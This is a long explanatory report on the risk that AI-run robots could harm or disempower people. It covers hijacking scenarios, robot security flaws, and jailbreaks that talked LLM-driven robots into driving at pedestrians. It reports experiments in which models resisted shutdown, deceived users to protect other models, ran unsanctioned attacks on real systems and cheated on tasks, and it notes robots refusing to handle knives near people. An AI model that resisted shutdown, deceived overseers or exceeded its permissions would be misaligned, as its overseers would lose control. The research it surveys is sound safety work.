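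On-board computing may matter less than the RAND paper implies. A puppeteer AI of the kind Isola describes controls robots from a data centre, so an attacker could use robots with modest computers. But the attacker would lose control of those robots if the connection failed, while a robot running AGI on board could keep operating.

The scenario therefore requires both AGI and large numbers of capable robots. Vermeer and colleagues note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly.

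### From stalking to general warfare

Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harms by severity and by attacker.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Threats to leaders and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Robot insurgency | General warfare |
| Organised group | Threats to rival groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
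| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

They think the worst attacks would take a state or something equally capable, and they include a misaligned AGI in that class.

Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby. Other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the danger area, and the attack disrupts a third of US container shipping. The damage could take a long time to repair if robots had replaced many of the workers who knew how to fix it.

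The example assumes that the explosives are already available. An attacker would have to obtain a large quantity and load it onto the vehicles, which a software update can't do. Human accomplices could, but then the attack would depend on people who might reveal the plan.

Even a successful attack of this kind would not bring humanity close to extinction. Putting eight billion people in similar danger would take 8,000 attacks of that size, and most people don't live near fuel tanks. The paper, which is about national security, mentions a possible threat to humanity but doesn't describe how hijacked robots could kill everyone.

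### Security flaws in robots on sale

Researchers reported serious flaws in three very different robots in 2026. The table summarises the accounts in Modern Robotics & A.I.

| Robot | What an attacker could do | Who was exposed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU humanoid | Take full control without a password | Robots within Bluetooth range | An update reportedly blocks the attack |
| Shark robot vacuums | Control the vacuum and, on some models, watch its camera | Other vacuums in the same region of a cloud service | Fixed in July |
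| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use | Steer the robot and watch its cameras | Robots whose internal Wi-Fi the attacker had joined | No fix reported |

The Shark flaw comes closest to the mass hijacking that RAND fears. In one day, the researcher saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million vacuums in a single cloud region, and about 674,000 of them sent a kind of reply linked to the flaw. That doesn't prove an attacker could have controlled all 674,000. The researcher bought two vacuums and used one to take over the other, but didn't take over any more. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

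The G1 is a more capable machine, but there is less evidence that an attack could reach many of them. Olivier Laflamme, who found the problem, says one hacked G1 could infect the next one in range, and has tested this on two robots in one room. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported in August that nobody had verified which software versions fixed the flaws. Unitree released its update on 1 September, and Laflamme hasn't checked it.

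Researchers have therefore demonstrated both parts of RAND's claim, but separately. The vacuums were numerous but nearly harmless, and the humanoids, which could do more, were few and close together. If humanoids became as common as vacuums and their makers were as careless about security, one flaw could expose a large number of these more capable robots to attack.

Robot makers seem slow to fix security flaws in their products. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database of known flaws on 2 December. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in, and 81 describe flaws that the group judged could seriously affect people's physical safety. The group could confirm a fix for only half of the 255, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The database counts published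 flaws, not vulnerable robots, and some makers may have fixed problems without announcing it. Still, the figures give reason to doubt that companies will apply good security practices unprompted.

Governments have begun to treat robots as a security risk. In July, the US communications regulator blocked new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs, partly over cybersecurity concerns (Miller, 2026, *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*).

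A hacked robot can also injure someone without needing much skill. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, describes a test presented at the IROS 2026 robotics conference in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. One stabbing in a test is weak evidence of how well a hacked robot could attack a person who ran away or fought back.

### Talking a robot into danger

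An attacker may be able to misuse a robot controlled by a language model without hacking into any system. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways to word such requests so that the models comply.

In *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, Choi describes an early test in which researchers built an automated system, RoboPAIR, to search for requests that would get past a robot's safeguards. They tried it on Unitree's Go2 robot dog, Clearpath Robotics' wheeled Jackal robot, and Dolphins, a language model that drives a simulated car. Within days, it succeeded 100% of the time on all three, although the researchers had full access to the code of only one. The systems accepted requests to drive into pedestrians and to look for places where a bomb would do harm.

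The success rate is striking, but it comes from three systems, one of them simulated. The researchers submitted the work to a 2025 conference, so the language models they tested are now old. The rate also measures only whether a robot accepted a dangerous command, which is easier than carrying out a complicated attack. As the low scores in RoboDojo show, a robot that accepts the command may still be too clumsy to carry it out.

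Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that several AI-controlled robots refused a direct order to hit someone but cooperated when researchers disguised the request. Barez gives no success rates, and one of the trials closely resembles the RoboPAIR work, so the article may not be independent evidence.

Barez does give a reason to expect the problem to last. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, but many robot actions are dangerous only in certain circumstances. Pouring boiling water takes the same movement whether it lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A filter that checks only the words of a command can't distinguish the two cases, so the robot has to recognize what is around it.

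An attacker who wants to control many robots through persuasion has to be able to send instructions to each one. A network flaw like the one in the Shark vacuums, or a single AI model that controls many robots, would make persuasion more dangerous because the same misleading request could reach thousands of machines.

### Robots built to kill

Household robots would be improvised weapons, but armed drones already kill large numbers of people. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in July that the country makes 10 million drones a year and aims to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Epoch AI estimated that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, including civilian ones.

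Drone deliveries to the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency also rose to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Despite the headline, that is a rise of about 270%, and it covers one agency's deliveries rather than all production. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones now account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). All of these numbers come from people with a stake in the drone programme, but they leave little doubt that drones have become a main weapon of the war.

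The production figures don't show how many of these machines can act on their own. The United Nations describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Many small attack drones aren't autonomous in this sense, because a pilot steers them by radio or through an optical fibre. Others follow a target by themselves once the pilot has chosen it, so jamming the radio at the last moment doesn't stop them. Weapons that find their own targets have existed for decades, but mostly for narrow tasks. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars.

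As long as each drone needs a pilot, an attacker with a million drones needs a great many pilots, any of whom could refuse. Software that chose the targets would let the attacker use the fleet without them. It would also make the drones harder to stop, because a drone that doesn't need a radio link keeps going when someone jams the signal.

The most obvious danger therefore comes from an army's own commander, or from an AI that a government has put in charge of its weapons. Neither would have to hack anything. Vermeer and colleagues leave this case out, since they consider hijacked civilian robots rather than military ones. But it matters a great deal for permanent disempowerment, because a dictator with obedient drones would depend less on soldiers who might desert.

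However, drones are poorly suited to killing everyone. Most small attack drones can be used only once, and someone has to charge the battery, attach the explosive and carry the drone to within range. If an attacker seized a month of Ukraine's production, about 830,000 drones, and each one killed a person, a far higher success rate than in war, about one person in 10,000 worldwide would die. To kill more, the attacker would need more drones from factories that still depend on people.

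### Treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, its members met in Geneva but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

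The 128 member states instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international agreement. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a text to write but the states that build the most advanced weapons can still block a binding version.

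A treaty would do the most to restrain governments that want to let machines decide whom to kill. It would do less to prevent hijacking, because a drone with a human operator can also have security flaws. A regime planning to seize permanent power would probably ignore the treaty.

### What the Robot Insurgency exercises found

Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise about rogue AI agents, examined what officials might do if many machines turned on people. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time and 50 in total. Only 17 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the last run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

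Players first learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption around the world, but they didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves, had spread across the world's networks and were taking control of factories. The agents made no demands and didn't communicate.

The right response depended on who was to blame. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and they would want to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to shut down networks quickly.

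Players in every run wanted to switch off the dangerous machines but doubted the government could. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and the government would need help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some players thought the machines would need physical switches, since a hijacked robot might ignore a command sent to its software. Players in two runs also worried that letting the government shut down so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

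Players thought a few steps were worth taking whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. They also wanted a response plan written before any crisis, and thought the United States didn't have one.

RAND wrote the attack into the scenario, so the exercises can't be used to estimate how likely a robot insurgency is. They are also limited evidence of how ready officials are, because only 17 officials took part and the organisers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

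### What would stop a hijacked fleet

An attacker who did seize many robots would soon face practical problems. Unitree's small G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a battery. At 4 kilometres an hour, it could walk about 8 kilometres before it needed a charger, and people could cut off the electricity. Cars are more worrying because they are heavy and fast and can travel hundreds of kilometres, but they have to stay mostly on roads, which people can block.

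Broken robots would also need mechanics. If 10% of the working robots broke down each day and nobody repaired them, fewer than half would still work after a week, and about 4% after a month. Real breakdown rates could be much lower, but fighting would damage robots more than lighter uses such as dancing in a shopping centre.

Differences between robots offer some protection too. An attacker who found a flaw in the G1 could not necessarily use it to control AgiBot's humanoids, and an AI would have to learn how each type of body moved. This protection would weaken if a few companies dominated the market or many makers relied on the same robot foundation model.

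Robots that depend on a distant data centre would stop if they lost their connection. An attacker could avoid this by choosing robots that run their own AI, but the current models that run on robots fail at most unfamiliar tasks. RAND's worst case requires robots that are both independent and competent, and few if any robots on sale today are both.

The most basic limit on such an attack is the number of capable robots. Makers shipped about 54,000 humanoid robots between the start of 2025 and September 2026, by Counterpoint's count. If all of them still worked and one attacker controlled them all, there would be about one for every 150,000 people on Earth. Many are also smaller than an adult.

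Nobody knows exactly how many robots it would take to control humanity, but military planning gives a rough idea. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies treated 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants as the usual minimum. If each robot did the work of one soldier, controlling eight billion people would take

8,000,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 160 million robots.

That is about 3,000 times the number of humanoids shipped since the start of 2025. Even at ten million a year, the top of Epoch AI's ambitious range for the end of 2030, factories would need 16 years to make that many. If the robots spent half their time charging, the number needed would double to 320 million.

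The estimate would be too high if drones did much of the work or if people helped, as Dutch officials did during the German occupation. It also doesn't apply to an AI that used a disease to kill people and needed robots only to find the survivors.

A single country would be much easier to control. By the same rule, controlling ten million people would take 200,000 robots, which the industry could make within a few years if demand soared. Robots could therefore help someone seize a small country long before there were enough of them to threaten humanity as a whole.

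## Would people keep control of robots run by AI?

People can usually stop a single robot by cutting its power, whatever its AI is trying to do. Stopping millions at once would be much harder if food, electricity and hospitals depended on them. In experiments, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, mostly when their instructions conflicted. Step 5 of the argument, that people fail to stop the machines, therefore depends on both how AI models behave and whether switches and limits work however the models behave.

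### Why an AI might resist shutdown

An AI could resist shutdown because being off would stop it from doing its job, even if it had no malice or fear of death. A robot that has to patrol a building, for example, can't do so while it is off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. Bostrom generalized it in 2012, arguing that certain intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. These aims include continuing to run and gaining resources, because money, computing power and spare parts help with most tasks. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

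An AI has a stronger incentive to prevent people from switching it off when its job is long. If an AI has to look after a warehouse for ten years, and its owner has a 5% chance of switching it off each year, there is a 40% chance that it will be switched off before it finishes. A robot with one afternoon's work has much less to gain from preventing a shutdown.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this reasoning doesn't show that people would struggle to stop an AI before it caused a catastrophe. An AI may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of staying on. A catastrophe would also make many goals harder to achieve. For example, an AI that runs a hospital would fail at its job if all the patients died.

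Defenders can reply that Thorstad's objection assumes training has given the AI the right goals and the right balance between them, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. An AI that cared only a little about people might still sacrifice them for something it cared about more. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, but whether it acts on that reason depends on its other goals.

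The philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to make the argument precise in 2024. He considered an AI that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. He assumed that the AI has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about what happens afterwards but not about whether it tampered with the button. He proved that such an AI will try to prevent a press if it prefers the future in which it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the future in which it is off. Only an AI that prefers neither future has no reason to interfere.

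Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out the effect of a person asking the AI to stop. A dog may want to eat something foul but still drop it when its owner asks. For an AI, the request is also evidence that something may be going wrong.

In an invented example, an AI expects 100 units of benefit from carrying on and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth 100 − 10 = 90 units. An urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 2%, which makes carrying on worth 100 − 200 = −100 units, so the AI shuts down. But an AI that counted the catastrophe as a loss of only 100 would still expect to gain 98 units, and would resist. An AI that was confident the people were mistaken might also resist.

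Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assumed that training determines what an AI does only in situations it has met, and that every set of goals consistent with its training is equally likely. If the AI then reached a new situation where it could shut down or settle permanently into any of nine other states, shutting down would be the best option for only about one in ten of those sets of goals.

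Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because AI models learn general ideas. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This objection works well for familiar kinds of decisions, but Thorstad grants that training may include too few examples of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the incentive altogether. They trained simple software agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The trained agents were about equally likely to have a short run or a long one, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such agents would skip the longer run half the time even if it offered far more coins. A robot that was just as indifferent to how long it ran might neglect maintenance it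 needs to keep doing useful work.

### Shutdown experiments

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports the most direct test on a robot. In this 2026 demonstration, a language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room with a red shutdown button in it. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model saw a person press the button and acted to keep the robot running. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this behaviour less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

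Ten physical trials are too few to measure a rate precisely, since three cases in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The button also didn't cut the robot's power directly, so the demonstration shows a weakness in one design of off switch, not that a robot can defeat every off switch.

Palisade had already found similar behaviour in software. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, published in 2026, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, according to Thorstad.

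Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The models had a task that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and nobody had made clear whether the task or the shutdown mattered more. The researchers varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
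|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the last three versions, in 500 runs each. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even looking around the computer's files. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini had received an advance warning and still didn't comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

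Schlatter and colleagues also tried explicit instructions, which worked less well. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own, which fits their view that small changes in wording matter a lot.

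The position of the instruction matters too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Schlatter and colleagues' finding that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules. This is worrying for robots, whose safety rules would normally be standing rules.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the results support the original concern, because the models avoided shutdown in order to finish a task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and developers can't write a rule against every harmful shortcut. A member of the team replied that if plain instructions can override such behaviour, the problem is much easier to solve than if an AI carries its own goals from one task to the next. The experiments can't show whether instructions will still work when AI systems take on longer and harder tasks.

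AIs in a fleet might also protect one another. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots defied instructions and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. The chatbots included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (OECD, 2026). If robots behaved this way, an operator couldn't rely on one robot to report or disable another.

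Shutdown tests can also miss subtler resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning other AI tasks into shutdown tests, acknowledges that an AI could pass by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. The method also tests only goals given in the prompt, not any the AI acquired in training.

### Break-ins and cheating by software agents

Evidence from outside shutdown experiments shows that AI can cause harm while pursuing an assigned task. All of it concerns software agents, not robots.

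In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. The models also ran without the security filters Anthropic applies to its public products.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where fifteen systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, but in most replays it continued.

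Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises, worked with other AIs or tried to hide what they had done. This is evidence that they were not secretly seeking power, but an AI can still hurt people by pursuing an ordinary task too single-mindedly. For example, a robot that mistook a real person for part of a simulation might not try to avoid hurting them.

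In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But a monitor that checks a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's output that nothing was real as true.

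Progress varies across companies, though. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. UK AISI, a British government institute, had turned off the model's security filters to see what it would attempt without them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each of its 25 scenarios five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

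GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But the test doesn't measure whether models resist shutdown, and a model that rarely cheats might still do so.

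People can still catch and stop today's agents. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 incidents involved both deception and actions beyond what the user had allowed, but no agent in those incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. METR thinks none of these agents has shown anything close to the ability to survive a serious effort to shut it down.

### Teaching robots to avoid harm

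A robot can be dangerous even if its AI accepts shutdown, because the AI may not recognise a hazard. A Google DeepMind study, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI models recognise hazards, using scenarios based on hospital injury reports. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios, but did worse with videos.

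The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture, such as by pointing only to objects its arms could lift. Even the best model broke the rules 38.6% of the time. Jindal and colleagues then trained models to reason about such limits before answering, and these models outperformed all the leading ones. Safety training can therefore help considerably, although answering questions about pictures is easier than controlling a moving machine.

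*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that controlled robot arms directly. The benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some instructions are harmful from the start, such as putting a phone in water. Others become dangerous partway through, as when a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. *LEASH* counted near misses as harm, including carrying a knife over someone's hand.

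They then added a separate safety layer, in which a fast AI model uses the camera images to score the safety of the task. It also scores each action before the robot carries it out, and checks again before the robot opens its gripper or pours something. If the score is too low, the software blocks the action. The table shows how often harm occurred.

| Model | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with safety layer | Physical robot, alone | Physical robot, with safety layer |
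|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

At least with Astra and Sol, the layer made the robots much safer while adding less than 2% to the time and about half a cent to the cost of each task. But a model that causes harm in 20% of runs would complete 13 runs without harm about once in 18 attempts, so the physical results don't prove that the robots are safe. The layer also couldn't fully make up for a bad controller, because part of the harm from Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna came from unstable movements rather than bad decisions.

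The physical robots also became too cautious around people. With or without the safety layer, Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and Argon never managed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or pass someone a small knife. Refusing these tasks is safe, but it would give an owner who wanted them done a reason to loosen the rules.

In an earlier and much smaller test, *RoboSafe* (2025), a similar guardrail stopped a robot arm from swinging a knife and from throwing a wooden block onto someone below. Neither guardrail would do much to stop an owner who wanted to cause harm, because whoever controls the robot's software can remove the guardrail.

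### Stopping one robot

Physical controls can work even when an AI doesn't follow its instructions. *The Law of Stop* explains that a model's output does nothing until a program acts on it, so stopping the system depends partly on what that program is allowed to do and who controls its permissions. An off switch that cuts power to the motors doesn't depend on the model's output. For example, the battery of a robot dog at the University of Melbourne has its own power switch. The university's *Operational Health & Safety* tells users to make the robot stand still before turning it off, because it could otherwise be damaged. A walking humanoid could also be damaged this way, and it could fall on someone.

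If nobody can reach a robot's off switch, the robot will still stop when its battery runs out, unless it can reach a charger or another robot brings it a fresh battery.

Speed limits make accidents less severe. The energy of a moving robot is proportional to the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A slower robot also stops sooner. Its stopping distance is

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

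Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres a second and, when braking, slows by 3 metres a second every second. If a simple controller reacts in a tenth of a second, the robot stops in about half a metre. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds to judge a single action. If the robot kept moving during that time, it would travel about 30 metres.

Industrial robots often have a separate safety controller that the AI planning the robot's work can't override. It runs simple, thoroughly tested rules, such as stopping the motors if someone enters a marked area. But such a controller can't detect whether the robot is pouring water into a cup or onto a laptop. Limiting the robot's force doesn't prevent every injury either, since a robot holding a knife can hurt someone with little force. And a robot too weak to injure anybody may also be too weak to lift a patient.

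AI models can handle more complicated situations but offer weaker guarantees. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that a similar feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot can use an AI model to avoid subtle hazards and a simple controller to stop the motors if the AI fails.

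### Stopping millions of robots

Some of these protections work just as well in a large fleet. If every robot has its own speed limiter, nobody has to watch each one. Random failures are manageable too. Suppose a robot's main switch and its backup each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other. Both would fail in one robot in 10,000, or 100 in a fleet of a million, and people could deal with those one by one.

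The greater danger is a fault that many robots share. Gemini's perfect record in 1,000 shutdown tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 robots in a million. Scattered failures at that rate would be a nuisance, but robots that run the same model could all misread a rare situation in the same way, which could affect the whole fleet at once. A defect in a shared safety controller would be just as widespread.

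Human supervision is expensive at this scale. If each person supervised ten robots, a million robots would need 100,000 supervisors at any moment, and more than 400,000 to cover the whole week. Employers buy robots partly to avoid such costs. Employers also have less reason to limit the robots' speed where no people are present, and running factories without pause would help make an industrial explosion fast.

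False alarms would create pressure to weaken the controls. If each robot stopped unnecessarily once a year, a fleet of a million would have about 2,700 false stops a day. Managers might respond by making the sensors less sensitive or letting AI decide which alarms to ignore.

A central off switch would need far fewer people, but outsiders might hijack it, and someone would have to be willing to use it. That decision gets harder as people rely more on the robots. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and stopping the robots for a week would do one. Stopping them makes sense if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. If hospitals, farms and power stations rely on the robots, and a week's stop would therefore do 100 units of harm, the chance has to be above 10%. An AI wouldn't have to disable the switch if it could keep people's estimate of that chance below 10%.

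Safety controllers could also lose their independence. If AI designs the controllers, writes their software and directs the robots that install them, one misaligned system might influence both a robot and the controller meant to stop it. Companies could prevent this by using different people and tools to build the safety systems and by keeping robots away from those systems, but that would cost more and slow production.

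Better design could make a shutdown less disruptive. Operators could stop the robots in one region, or robots of one type, at a time, and people could stay trained to run essential services by hand. Regular drills in which operators actually switched off part of the fleet would show whether the switches worked and how long people could manage without the machines. If the drills became too disruptive to hold, that would be a sign that people were losing the ability to stop the robots.

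## Would cost, regulation and slow adoption limit the danger?

Cost, regulation and slow adoption would probably delay the spread of capable robots by years, but not prevent it. They would slow steps 2 to 4 of the argument, in which AI gains physical reach and the machines multiply and learn to do without people. They would slow step 1, self-improvement, much less, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or safety inspectors. US lawmakers have proposed limits on self-improvement, but none had become law by early December 2026.

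### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, not years. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. A breakthrough in AI speeds up only the invention of methods.

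Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. The gains came after factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

The need for safety slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which supplied better data. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this process took more than two decades, because developers could expand the driving only as far as safety allowed at each stage. Robots that work near people face the same limit.

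A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The guide concedes that its view is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but disputes that AI will be easy to control.

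Slow adoption also offers little protection against people who want to cause harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. A hospital might test a robot for years before letting it near patients, but a dictator or a hostile AI would not. Armies at war also accept risks that hospitals don't, which helps explain how Ukraine came to make millions of drones a year. Slow adoption therefore protects people mainly by limiting the number of robots that someone could misuse.

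### Starship's delivery robots

Lee cited Starship's sidewalk robots as evidence that physical technology spreads slowly, and the company's growth since then mostly supports him. Starship started in 2014, had a small test fleet in 2016, and launched its first commercial service, grocery delivery in Milton Keynes, England, in 2018. By April 2026 it had made ten million deliveries and had more than 3,000 robots at about 300 locations in eight countries, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries*. That is about one robot for every 2.7 million people.

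The company's own figures suggest that one reason for the slow growth is how little each robot saves. Its robots have made about 200 million road crossings for ten million deliveries, or 20 crossings per delivery. They now make about 125,000 crossings a day, which implies roughly 6,000 deliveries, or only two per robot. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* puts the saving over ordinary delivery at $3 to $4 per delivery, so each robot saves about $6 to $8 a day, a small return for setting up in a new town. The economics may be improving, since Stenlund (2026) reports in *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* that the company says it is close to a cost of under £1 per delivery.

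Starship is now trying to grow much faster, with a target of 12,000 robots by 2027 (Estonia.ee, *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*). The company is moving 1,200 robots from US college campuses to cities, where crowded pavements are harder to navigate, so that it can concentrate on groceries (Knutsson, 2026, *Starship delivery robots leave campuses for cities*).

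Better software alone can't solve some of the problems Starship's delivery robots have had in cities. In Sheffield, the company paused its service because of vandalism and residents' worries about privacy and jobs, as Тітаренко reports in *Повстання проти машин*. In October 2026, one of its robots entered a crossing in Tallinn on a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply, hurting up to nine passengers, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship said night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals had confused the robot. Better AI might have read the signal correctly despite those conditions.

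### Waymo's driverless taxis

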